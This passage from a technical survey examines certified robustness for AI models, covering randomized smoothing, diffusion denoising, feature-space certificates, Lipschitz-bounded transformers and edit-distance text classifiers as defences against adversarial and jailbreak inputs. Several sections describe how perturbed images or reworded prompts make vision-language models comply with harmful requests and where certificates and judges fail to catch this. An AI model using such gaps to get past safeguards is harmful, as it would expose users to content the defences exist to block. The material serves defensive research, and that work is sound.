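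| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Largest certified radius with $\sigma=0.5$ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

Increasing the number of noisy copies from 100,000 to a million adds only 0.26 to the certified radius. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a single graphics card.

Taking the vote without computing a radius is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, although the system abstained on 12% of test pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause more abstentions by pushing pictures towards a tie. A chatbot could treat abstentions as refusals, so that such an attack would cause over-refusal but not harmful answers.

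### Denoising before classification

An ordinary classifier isn't trained on such noisy images and usually fails on them. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1, using the best noise level for each radius. Retraining a large model this way takes a lot of compute. Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, instead puts a denoiser in front of the classifier. The theorem holds for any base model, including a denoiser and classifier combined, so the proof doesn't change.

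The denoisers in recent work are diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures by removing it step by step. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. It finds the diffusion step whose noise level matches $\sigma$ and removes all the noise at once, since going step by step is slow and accumulates errors. The result is the original picture plus $\sigma$ times the error in the estimated noise. At high noise levels, this can differ a lot from the pictures the classifier trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore train the classifier on noise chosen to make it fail, and report higher certified accuracy on ImageNet and two smaller data sets.

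*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level $\sigma$ separately for each picture. More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the picture, and the best compromise differs between pictures. Choosing $\sigma$ this way can invalidate the proof, because an attacker might change the choice. The paper proves that the certificate still holds if $\sigma$ stays constant throughout the certified region. The method uses a second smoothed classifier to pick $\sigma$, certifies that pick too, and reports the smaller of the two radii. The table gives its certified robust accuracy on ImageNet in percent, with 10,000 noisy copies per picture. Multiscale is an earlier method that also varies the noise.

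| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, $\sigma=0.5$ | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Denoising, $\sigma=1$ | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale, $\sigma$ of 0.5 or 1 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing, $\sigma$ of 0.5 or 1 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report that dual smoothing gains 17.1% over Multiscale at radius 1. Plain denoising with $\sigma=0.5$ does better than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, even though they fine-tuned the classifier for dual smoothing and used an off-the-shelf one for plain denoising. Plain denoising's certified accuracy drops to zero at radius 2 because 10,000 noisy copies of an image can't certify a radius beyond 1.60 at that noise level. Dual smoothing has the advantage that a single system still certifies some images at radius 2.

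The 52.4% at radius 1 is more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4%, but reaching it takes 10,000 runs of a denoiser and a classifier, which together have 857 million parameters, while LipNeXt needs one run.

### Estimating the vote without noisy runs

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains over ordinary smoothing with much less computation. With $\sigma=0.5$, its networks, which were not trained on noise, reach a certified robust accuracy at radius 1 of 75.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.8% for ordinary smoothing of a noise-trained network. On ImageNet, the reported accuracy is 46.5%, compared with 34.6%, and the time per image falls from 123.5 seconds to 10.8.

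The method avoids running noisy copies by approximating what the noise would do. It computes the network's features $\phi(x)$ for the clean picture, together with the matrix $J$ of their slopes, and assumes that

$$\phi(x+\varepsilon)\approx\phi(x)+J\varepsilon .$$

If the features changed linearly like this, Gaussian noise on the image would produce Gaussian class scores centred on the clean scores. Lin and colleagues convert those scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities. Sampling from it takes little compute, so they draw samples, count how often the top class has the highest probability, and put that share into the usual formula for the radius.

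The straight-line assumption is reasonable for small noise, as Lin and colleagues state, but noise with a length of 194 is not small. For a one-dimensional example of how the assumption can fail, suppose a classifier gives the right label when the score $1-z^2$ is positive, the input is $z=0$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The slope at 0 is zero, so the approximation predicts that noise never changes the label and that the vote share is 100%. But only about 16% of noisy copies fall between −1 and 1, where the label is right, so the smoothed classifier gets the input wrong.

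A comparison by Lin and colleagues suggests that something similar happens in real networks. Ordinary smoothing of an ImageNet classifier without noise training scores 0.4% at radius 0, so the right class almost never wins the true vote. They report 67.0% for their method in the same setting, though they don't state that both results come from the same network. If the networks are comparable, their method badly overestimates the vote share.

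Neither proof bounds the error of the straight-line approximation. One derives the Gaussian scores from that approximation, and the other bounds the error of the step from Gaussian scores to the Dirichlet distribution. The confidence interval covers only the random error from sampling that distribution. The smoothing theorem doesn't apply either, because it compares averages of one fixed function at two nearby pictures, while this method builds a new linear function at each picture. Until someone bounds the approximation error, the method's radii are estimates, not certificates.

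### A certificate for the features themselves

The methods so far certify a label chosen by vote. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies the vector that an image encoder produces, which is the most direct guarantee on an internal representation. An encoder is the part of a vision-language model that turns a picture into features for the language model. Xia and colleagues scale each feature vector $f(x)$ to length 1 and define the smoothed encoder $\hat f(x)$ as the average of $f(x+\varepsilon)$ over the noise $\varepsilon$. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

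The certificate depends on how well the features survive random noise. Let $c$ be the average cosine similarity between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean picture, and let $S=(1+c)/2$, which lies between 0 and 1. For every attacked picture $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, the theorem guarantees that

$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'),f(x)\big)\;\ge\;2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1,$$

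provided that $\Phi^{-1}(S)$ is greater than $\epsilon/\sigma$.

The proof reuses the Lipschitz result. For a fixed clean feature vector $v=f(x)$, the function $(1+v\cdot f(z))/2$ of the image $z$ takes values between 0 and 1, so its average over the noise, passed through $\Phi^{-1}$, changes by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$ over a distance $\epsilon$. This bounds the product $v\cdot\hat f(x')$ from below. An average of vectors of length 1 has length at most 1, so dividing by its length to get the cosine cannot lower a positive value.

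Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and $c=0.9$, so that $S=0.95$. The similarity is then at least 0.75 after a change of length 0.25, and at least 0.5 after any change of length up to 0.49. A similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, which is a weak guarantee for anything that depends on the feature's direction. If the clean vector has a similarity of 0.9 to some fixed direction, a vector 60 degrees from the clean one can have a similarity to that direction as low as 0.07, so a score measured along a direction, as the refusal score is, could lose almost all of its value.

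Most existing encoders handle noise poorly, so Xia and colleagues add a module called the Gaussian Smoothness Booster, which keeps the encoder frozen and places one network before it and another after it. The first is a small denoiser with about 10 million parameters that cleans the picture before encoding. It is trained both to restore the picture and to bring the features back to their clean values. The second network adds a correction to the encoder's features. Its training rewards similarity to the clean features, penalises changes in their overall mean and spread, and keeps the correction near zero when there is no noise. The theorem still applies because the encoder with these two networks is another base model.

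Xia and colleagues tested three encoders on 2,500 ImageNet pictures from 50 classes, using 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. One was CLIP, a widely used encoder trained to match pictures with captions. With $\sigma=0.5$, the booster raised the average radius within which the similarity is guaranteed to stay above 0.5 from 0.101 to 0.455. The share of pictures certified at distance 0.25 rose from 2.6% to 94.3%, and the share at distance 0.5 rose from zero to 37.2%. Almost none were certified at 0.75. Xia and colleagues describe computing these radii from the estimated $S$ and mention a lower confidence bound only for ordinary smoothing, so the feature radii are slightly less secure than the theorem suggests.

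Real attacks needed much larger changes than those the certificate covers, so the features are probably much more robust than it can prove. The stronger of two attacks, with full access to the encoder and the booster, left the similarity above 0.5 for 98% of pictures at distance 2, 58.2% at distance 4 and 5.4% at distance 8.

A certificate for features becomes a certificate for a decision when the decision depends only on which of several fixed vectors is most similar to the feature. Let the clean feature have similarity $a_1$ to the winning vector and $a_2$ to a rival, and let the two vectors have similarity $\rho$ to each other. The winner is safe from that rival if the similarity between the clean and attacked features stays above

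$$\sqrt{1-\frac{(a_1-a_2)^2}{2(1-\rho)}} .$$

If the winner scores 0.8 and the rival 0.2, with $\rho=0.1$, this threshold is 0.89. If they score 0.35 and 0.25, with $\rho=0.6$, it is 0.994, so even a tiny rotation of the feature could change the decision.

The results follow this pattern. On the 50-class task, SigLIP 2, the best of the three encoders, reached a certified robust accuracy of 64.0% at radius 1, close to the 67.6% from ordinary smoothing with the same encoder. Neither figure is comparable to the thousand-class figures above. On a task that matches photographs with captions, where many captions are similar, it found the right caption for 67.7% of clean photographs but certified only 16.0% at radius 0.5, with $\sigma=0.25$.

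### From image features to a chatbot's answers

Xia and colleagues also put the smoothed encoder into LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and attacked it. Under the strongest attack, the model classified 3.8% of pictures correctly without smoothing and 87.2% with it. Smoothing also reduced the share of answers containing the attacker's chosen label from 81.0% to 0.2%. For captions, it raised accuracy under attack from 1% to 65%. The defence averages eight noisy copies and increases the time per reply from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds.

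The certificate does not explain these test results. The attacks could change every colour value by up to 16/255, which on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels amounts to a Euclidean distance of up to 24, about ninety times the average certified radius of CLIP's features at the noise level used. The theorem also applies to the exact average over the noise, and an average of eight copies can differ noticeably from it. Xia and colleagues note that their certificates for decisions may not extend to open-ended answers. A language model does more than compare the feature with a few fixed vectors, and the theorem does not limit how the model's text changes when the feature turns by 60 degrees.

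*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by treating everything from the picture to the finished answer as one base model. The researchers keep the text prompt fixed, add noise to the picture and let the model write a complete answer for each noisy copy. A second language model, the judge, labels each answer harmful or harmless. The output is then one of two labels, so the smoothing theorem applies without any bound on the language model. If harmless is the more common label, no change to the picture within the certified radius can make harmful the more common one.

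Judges make mistakes, and Seferis and colleagues work out the effect. Suppose the judge mislabels a share $e$ of answers, with $e$ below a half, and is equally likely to err in either direction. If a share $p$ of answers is really harmless, the judge will call a share

$$q=p(1-e)+(1-p)e$$

harmless. Whenever $q$ is above a half, $p$ is at least as large as $q$, so using the judge's count gives a radius that is too small if anything. With $q=0.90$ and $e=0.05$, the true share is 0.94.

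This conclusion depends on the errors being symmetric. Suppose a judge never flags a harmless answer but misses a fifth of the harmful ones. If only 45% of answers are harmless, the judge will label 56% of all answers harmless, and the system would certify a prompt for which most answers are harmful. This kind of error matters for jailbreak defences because harmful answers may be written in ways that the judge misses.

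Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6 on harmful requests from earlier work, in which an altered picture had made a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They used $\sigma=0.5$ and found average radii similar to those of image classifiers. Some requests could not be certified because the model gave mostly harmful answers under noise alone.

Their other contribution is an approximate rule that $n$ samples yield a fraction $1-1.64\,z/\sqrt n$ of the radius that unlimited samples would give, where $z$ is 3.29 at their confidence level. In their experiments, 100 samples kept about half of the radius that 10,000 gave, and lowered certified robust accuracy by about 15%. This is a larger loss than they suggest when they describe reducing computation by two to three orders of magnitude with minimal loss. On four data-centre graphics cards, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took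 38. A hundred samples might be practical for a chatbot if half the radius is enough.

The smoothed system also returns a label, but a user wants an answer. If the chatbot shows the answer from one random noisy copy, a majority of harmless answers gives little protection. With a harmless share of 0.99 on the original picture and $\sigma=0.5$, an attack of length 1 could raise the share of harmful answers to 37% while the certificate still holds. By the formula for the shifted cloud, the harmless share on the original picture must be at least 99.96% to keep harmful answers below 1% against any change of length 0.5. Proving that at 99.9% confidence takes nearly 16,000 samples, all of them harmless.

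### The picture is covered and the prompt is not

These methods give two different guarantees for the image channel. Seferis and colleagues certify the majority label of the answers, but only for one text prompt at a time. Xia and colleagues' certificate holds for any prompt, because the encoder takes only the image as input, but it covers only the image features and does not guarantee the model's answer.

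Both cover only small changes to a particular picture. This helps when an honest user or a software agent passes on a picture that someone else has tampered with slightly. It helps much less against a user who wants a harmful answer, because that user can upload any picture. Turning just 100 pixels from white to black, as a few written words might, moves a picture by about 17, far outside every certified radius reported here. Xia and colleagues list attacks that change a picture's meaning as future work.

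The guarantee doesn't cover the text prompt. The proof compares the averages of one function at two nearby pictures, and the prompt is part of what defines that function. Changing a word of the prompt gives a different function, which the theorem doesn't relate to the first. The same picture could have a harmless share of 0.99 with one prompt and 0.01 with another, and both certificates would be valid. If a jailbreak works through its wording alone, an attacker can attach a blank picture, and smoothing will then certify, with a large radius, that the model complies.

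Seferis and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise also has no direct counterpart for words. One can instead add noise to the embeddings or replace tokens at random, but each choice changes the distance the certificate measures, and so which prompts it covers.

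## Language models trained under a smoothness bound

Adding noise to an image does not protect the prompt. A more direct remedy would be a language model that is smooth by design, with a known Lipschitz bound from the embeddings to the output, as LipNeXt has for images. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) built such models with up to 145 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (2019). They capped the norm of every weight matrix throughout training, so the finished model still satisfies the bound.

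### Where an ordinary transformer loses its bound

Attention mixes information between positions. It multiplies the representation at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, then scores every pair of positions by the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. The softmax function turns each position's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output at that position is the weighted average of the values.

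*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz bound. To see why, suppose three tokens are the numbers $0$, $M$ and $-M$, and each serves as its own query, key and value. The first token's attention scores are all 0, so the three weights are equal and its output is the mean, 0. If the first token increases slightly, the weight on $M$ rises and the weight on $-M$ falls. The slope of its output at 0 is $(2M^2+1)/3$, which is 67 when $M=10$ and 6,667 when $M=100$, and grows without limit as $M$ increases.

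The slope is finite if the inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a vocabulary has finitely many tokens, so the embeddings are always bounded. This guarantees a finite slope only for the first layer. Later layers take the outputs of earlier ones, so bounding their slope also requires bounding how large those outputs can become.

Residual connections cause a different problem because each one can double the bound. A transformer layer normally adds a block's output to its input, giving $x+\text{block}(x)$. Even if the block has a bound of 1, the sum can have a bound of 2, because the block's output may change in the same direction as $x$. With 24 such connections, the bound is $2^{24}$, about 17 million.

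Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, adds to the difficulty because it magnifies very small vectors. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) cites a bound of $|\gamma|/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for it, where $\gamma$ is a learned scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\gamma=1$ and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the bound is a factor of 1,000 for each normalisation layer.

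### Making each part smooth

Newhouse and colleagues measure a vector by its RMS norm, the root of the mean of its squared entries, so a vector whose entries all have size 1 has norm 1 however many entries it has. They measure the distance between two prompts of equal length by the largest RMS change at any position. Euclidean distance would make the bound depend on prompt length. If all $N$ positions attend to a single token, moving that token by $\delta$ moves all $N$ outputs by $\delta$, a Euclidean change of $\sqrt N\,\delta$, but the largest change at any position is still $\delta$.

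For the residual connections they use an average, following earlier work by Large and colleagues:

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\text{block}(x),$$

where $N$ is now the number of residual connections. If the block has a bound of 1, so does the average, and any number of such layers in a row still has a bound of 1.

The attention scores change too. Transformers usually divide each dot product by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query, because two random vectors with entries of typical size 1 have a dot product of about $\sqrt d$. Two aligned vectors have a dot product of $d$, however, so the worst case calls for division by $d$. With that change, attention has a bound of

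$$\max\big(1,\;\|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big)$$

with respect to the combined changes in its queries, keys and values. The proof splits the change in the output into two parts. If the weights stay fixed and the values move, the average moves no further than the values do. If the values stay fixed and the weights move, the change is limited by the sizes of the values and of the queries or keys. An overall factor of a third compensates for feeding the same input into all three.

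They remove layer normalisation. They also replace the baseline's activation function, a squared ReLU whose slope grows with its input. The replacement is GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, divided by its maximum slope of 1.1289.

The weight matrices still need limits. Most language models train with AdamW, an optimiser whose updates can have a large spectral norm. Newhouse and colleagues use Muon, which makes all the singular values of an update (the factors by which it stretches different directions) roughly equal. The learning rate $\eta$ then determines the size of an update, so ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a fraction $\lambda\eta$ at each step, strictly limits their spectral norm. One step takes a norm of $w$ to at most $w(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta$, so the norm can't grow past $1/\lambda$.

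Weight decay shrinks every singular value of a weight matrix by the same factor. Newhouse and colleagues propose spectral soft cap, which mostly shrinks the large ones. It applies $\sigma\mapsto\sigma-\alpha\sigma^3$ and then $\sigma\mapsto\sigma+\alpha\sigma^3$ to every singular value $\sigma$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a value of 1 falls to 0.973, while a value of 0.1 hardly changes. This can be computed by matrix multiplication alone, without finding the singular values first. They choose $\alpha$ so that each step's shrinkage cancels the largest growth Muon can cause. A simpler alternative, spectral normalisation, divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value.

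In a sweep of 2,400 small training runs, Muon gave both lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. On CIFAR-10 images, a network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2 and matched the 45% accuracy of an AdamW network with a bound of 7,618.8. The smoother network also kept more of its accuracy under attack, but Newhouse and colleagues ran these attacks only on images.

### Adding up the bound

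The calculation goes through the network twice, first to bound the size of the activations. Embeddings have norm at most 1. If every weight matrix has norm at most $\sigma$ and there are 24 residual connections, an attention block can multiply the activation bound by $\tfrac{23}{24}+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{72}$. An MLP block, which applies two matrices with the activation function between them, can multiply it by $\tfrac{23}{24}+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{27.1}$.

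The second pass multiplies the Lipschitz bounds. An attention block has bound $\sigma^4a^2$ if its input activations have norm at most $a$ and $\sigma a$ is at least 1. An MLP block has bound $\sigma^2$. With the residual connection, each block multiplies the running total by $\tfrac{23}{24}+\tfrac{1}{24}L_{\text{block}}$, where $L_{\text{block}}$ is the block's own bound.

The published formula also divides the MLP's Lipschitz bound by 1.1289. This counts the rescaling of GeLU twice, because the rescaled function already has a slope of at most 1. Correcting the error raises the smoothest model's bound by only about 6%, but a certificate would need the correct figure.

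With a cap of 1, the layers together have a bound of 1. The recipe gives about $10^7$ with a cap of 2, $10^{137}$ with a cap of 8 and $10^{274}$ with a cap of 16, before any scaling of the output. Newhouse and colleagues report $10^{134}$ and $10^{264}$ for spectral normalisation at caps of 8 and 16. Most of the growth comes from the factor $a^2$. With a cap of 16, the activation bound grows 47-fold with each pair of blocks, and every later attention block squares it. This accounts for about 221 of the 274 factors of ten.

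### Accuracy under the bound

The first language model, with about 2 million parameters, learned to predict the next character in the works of Shakespeare. With a smoothness bound below 2, it predicted 60% of characters correctly. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. Loosening the bound to about 6 lowered the loss to 1.20. The task is much easier than a chatbot's because there are only a few dozen characters to choose from.

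The larger models were trained on internet text. The baseline was an entry from a public competition to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible, so it was well tuned. The table also includes LipsFormer, an earlier smooth design that doesn't cap its weights during training.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
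| Baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 has a loss of 5.05, so it is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens. The baseline has a loss of 3.28, which corresponds to 27 tokens. Newhouse and colleagues needed a cap of 16 and four times as much training text to match the baseline. They report no large model with a cap between 1 and 8, so nobody knows how quickly accuracy recovers as the bound rises from 10.

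Attention probably explains much of the lost accuracy. If queries and keys have norm at most 1, dividing by $d$ keeps every score between −1 and 1. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a position can then give at most 0.7% of its attention to any one token, so it can hardly look up a name or follow a reference. If queries and keys can have norms up to 2, scores can reach 4 and the maximum share rises to 75%. But raising the cap on all the weights from 1 to 2 also raises the bound from 1 to ten million.

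The caps did allow the models to train stably without layer normalisation or the other usual safeguards. The same architecture failed to train without the caps.

### How loose the bound is

The true Lipschitz constant of the best model is surely far below $10^{264}$. The calculation allows for activations with a norm of about $10^{20}$, but the largest entry that Newhouse and colleagues found in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. Some unusual prompt might produce larger activations. Even proving that no activation has a norm above 1 would not be enough, because the same recipe would still give a bound of about $10^{53}$ with a cap of 16.

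The slack comes from multiplying the components' worst cases together, as it does for image networks, rather than from treating each component too pessimistically. *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) proves a bound of one half for softmax alone. It reports slopes of 0.4999 on attention scores from GPT-2 and 0.4995 on scores from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so single steps do come close to their worst case on real text.

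A local Lipschitz bound avoids some of this by covering only the inputs near a given prompt. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) measured the local slope of attention layers and found that it grew roughly with the fourth root of prompt length on real text, and with the square root on text chosen to make the slope steep. Lengthening a prompt from 100 tokens to 10,000 would then raise the slope about threefold on real text and tenfold on the adversarial text. A certificate needs an upper limit on the slope everywhere within the radius, so measuring the slope at one prompt is not enough.

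For images this radius is tiny, so a local bound can be much lower than the global one. For text, if distance is measured by the largest change at any position, a neighbourhood large enough to contain one ordinary token swap also contains most other prompts of the same length, so a local bound is nearly a global bound. Restricting the proof to changes at a few positions would help, but the certificate would then need a distance that counts changed tokens.

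### A bound of 10 applied to refusal

Newhouse and colleagues didn't train their models to refuse anything, and a model with 21% accuracy couldn't hold a conversation. But if a much better model had the same bound of 10, and its refusal score were 5 above the threshold, measured in the units to which the bound applies, the certified radius would be $5/10=0.5$.

Embeddings have norm at most 1, so two tokens are at most 2 apart, and random ones are about $\sqrt2\approx1.4$ apart. If both embeddings have norm 1, a replacement within 0.5 of the original must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.875 to it. Perhaps a few alternative spellings or capitalised forms are that close. The certificate would still hold if an attacker made such a swap at every position at once, but it wouldn't cover replacing a single word with an unrelated one or adding a suffix, which makes the prompt longer.

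The radius would be smaller still if the margin were the lead of one opening word over another. The published bound measures the output by its RMS norm over the whole vocabulary. If an RMS change of 1 across 50,000 scores were concentrated in two of them, their difference could change by $\sqrt{2\times50{,}000}\approx316$. If "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 5, the bound of 10 therefore certifies that lead only to a radius of about 0.0016. Using the two relevant rows of the output matrix would give a tighter bound, since the general one has to hold for any pair of tokens.

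A radius can be too large to be useful. Because the distance is the maximum over positions, replacing every token in a prompt counts no more than replacing one. A radius of 2 would cover every prompt of the same length, so the system would have to refuse all of them or none. Even a radius slightly above 1.4, enough to cover one typical token swap, would cover most prompts of that length.

Lowering the Lipschitz bound can't remove this limit, because the certified radii of the rat question and the guest question can't add up to more than the distance between the two questions. If the two words are 1.4 apart, at least one radius is 0.7 or less. Moving the embeddings further apart doesn't solve it either, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, and that many vectors with norm at most 1 can't all be more than $\sqrt2$ from each other.

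### Whether smoothness has to cost accuracy

The poor accuracy may come from current designs and training methods rather than from smoothness itself. Predicting text doesn't obviously require a steep function. Suppose that changing "France" to "Italy" in a question about capitals should turn a 5-point lead for "Paris" into a 5-point lead for "Rome". If the embeddings of the two countries are 1.4 apart, the difference between the two scores must change by 10 over that distance. That is a slope of about 7, far below $10^{264}$.

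A theorem supports the reply. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, design a transformer whose output can't move further than the token at the position being processed, as long as the rest of the prompt stays fixed. Their attention layer replaces a token's vector $x$ with

$$x-\eta\sum_j w_j\,Ay_j ,$$

where the $y_j$ are the tokens in the context, $A$ is a learned matrix and the $w_j$ are softmax weights. This is a step downhill on a convex function, a bowl-shaped surface whose form depends on the context. If the step is short enough, two points that both take it end up no further apart than they started. The MLP blocks work in the same way.

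Furuya and colleagues prove that these networks can approximate, to any accuracy, every function that outputs a single number and has a smoothness bound of 1 in the current token and some chosen bound $C$ in the context. A refusal score is a single number, so the theorem applies if the ideal refusal score meets these bounds. No similar theorem exists yet for functions with many outputs, such as the scores for a whole vocabulary.

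The theorem doesn't specify how large the network must be or show that training would find it. Furuya and colleagues add that the permitted step size depends on the range of inputs to each layer, which is hard to estimate, so their design doesn't yet yield a practical certificate. The theorem does rule out one explanation of the 21% accuracy, that transformers with small bounds can't represent most smooth functions.

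The theorem also uses a different distance between contexts, the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the tokens have to move to turn one context into the other. It ignores order, so the vectors have to encode word order. It is better than the maximum because it accounts for how many tokens change and can compare prompts of different lengths. Adding 20 tokens to a 100-token request moves the context by at most about 0.33.

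But the limit from the rat and guest questions applies here too. In a prompt of 100 tokens, changing one word by 1.4 moves the context by only 0.014. For that change to move the refusal score by 10, from 5 above the threshold to 5 below it, $C$ has to be at least 714. The certified radius on each side is then at most $5/714=0.007$, half the distance between the two prompts. A smooth model could in principle be accurate, but its certificates couldn't cover a one-word change that alters the right answer.

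### What large-scale training uses these constraints for

Researchers now train larger language models with limits on their spectral norms, but for stability and speed rather than certified robustness. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the spectral norm of each hidden weight matrix fixed throughout training, including in models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. At 1.7 billion parameters, the method reached AdamW's final loss in 19% fewer steps than AdamW, compared with 12% fewer for Muon. Each step took 11% longer than Muon's, so Muon was slightly faster overall. The largest activations were about a hundred times bigger with AdamW than with the fixed-norm method.

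None of this gives a certificate. The 1.7-billion-parameter model keeps its normalisation layers, dot-product attention and ordinary residual connections. It has 28 layers with two residual connections each, so even if every block had a bound of 1, each residual connection would contribute a factor of 2, and the product would be $2^{56}$, or about $7\times10^{16}$.

Other work shows the same priorities. *Musec* (2026) reports spectral norms of 300 to 400 under plain Muon at a high learning rate, and below 10 with its own clipping method. Norms below 10 are low enough to prevent instability but far too high for a bound that multiplies them across dozens of matrices. *Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints* constrains only two kinds of weight matrix, and only early in training, because those slow learning down, whereas a certificate would need limits on every weight matrix at the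 end of training. *MuonGS* (2026) moves further from what a certificate needs by letting weight norms grow slowly, and finds that this gives better predictions on long training runs than holding them fixed.

*Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) argues that constraints on the weights can take over the stabilising role of normalisation layers. Removing those layers could help certification, because they are among the steepest parts of the network. However, in their October 2026 review of the field, Brau and colleagues consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

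Pethick's work, from November 2026, suggests a way to stop the bound from growing with depth. It concerns models that apply the same block many times to an internal state $z$ and feed the encoded prompt $u$ back in at every step:

$$z_{\text{new}}=\beta u+(1-\beta)\,T(z).$$

If the block $T$ has bound $L$ and $(1-\beta)L$ is less than 1, the state settles at a single point, and changing $u$ by a distance $\delta$ moves that point by at most

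$$\frac{\beta}{1-(1-\beta)L}\,\delta .$$

With $\beta=\tfrac12$, the factor is 1 for $L=1$ and 2 for $L=1.5$, no matter how many times the model repeats the block. Pethick uses this property to explain why such models can learn from only their last few steps, and does not use it to certify prompts. A certificate would also need bounds for the layers that encode the prompt and produce the output, and the distances between tokens would limit it as before.

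To bound the block, Pethick uses a form of attention in which the weights each token gives out sum to 1, and so do the weights it receives. No token can then strongly influence all the others, which removes the $\sqrt N$ growth in Euclidean distance. Chatbots can't adopt this directly, because each token in them attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token has to give all its weight to itself, which uses up all the weight it can receive. The second token can then attend only to itself, and so on through the prompt, so no information passes between tokens.

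## Text classifiers that are smooth in edit distance

If a certificate measures distance by how far embeddings move, a radius that covers one ordinary word swap also covers most prompts of the same length. Counting edits avoids this problem, because changing ten words is a larger distance than changing one. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a text classifier whose scores are meant to change by only a limited amount for each edited character.

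The distance is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. Turning "bomb" into "tombs" takes one substitution and one insertion, so the two words are 2 apart. Adding "so " to the start of a prompt shifts every later character three places, but the edit distance is only 3.

### A Lipschitz bound for strings

LipsLev takes single characters as input rather than tokens. It converts each character into an embedding, applies a convolution, sets negative values to zero and sums the results over all positions. A final layer turns the sum into one score per class.

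Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound the whole classifier by multiplying the bounds of its layers, which requires a distance that works between layers. They use the ERP distance, because edit distance would count the slightest change to a vector as a full edit. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the ERP distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between the two. For example, the ERP distance between the sequences (3, 5) and (3, 2, 6) is 3, which is 2 for inserting the 2 plus 1 for changing 5 to 6.

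One character edit then costs at most $M$, the largest length of any embedding or distance between two embeddings. The convolution slides a window of $q$ positions along the text, multiplies each vector in the window by its own matrix $K_i$ and adds the results. If one vector changes, it affects $q$ windows, through a different matrix each time, so the total change in the output is at most the sum of the matrices' norms times the change in the vector. For two classes with final weights $w_a$ and $w_b$, the published bound on how much the gap between their scores can change per edit is

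$$G=\|w_a-w_b\|\times\big(\|K_1\|+\dots+\|K_q\|\big)\times M .$$

During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's bound, so $G$ is at most 1. The certified radius is again the margin divided by $G$, rounded down to a whole number of edits. With a margin of 2.7 and $G=1$, the certified radius is 2, and computing it takes one run of the classifier.

### Insertions break the published bound

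The argument works for substitutions and for characters added at either end of the text, but not for insertions or deletions in the middle. Inserting a vector of zeros between two characters adds nothing to the ERP distance, but it pushes them apart, so every window that spanned both now contains a different combination of characters, and the output can change.

A small example shows that the final bound fails too. The alphabet has two letters, with embeddings 1 and 0, and the single filter has ten weights that alternate between 1 and −1. The published bound is 10 per edit, but deleting a zero from the middle of a long string of alternating letters changes the total by 15.

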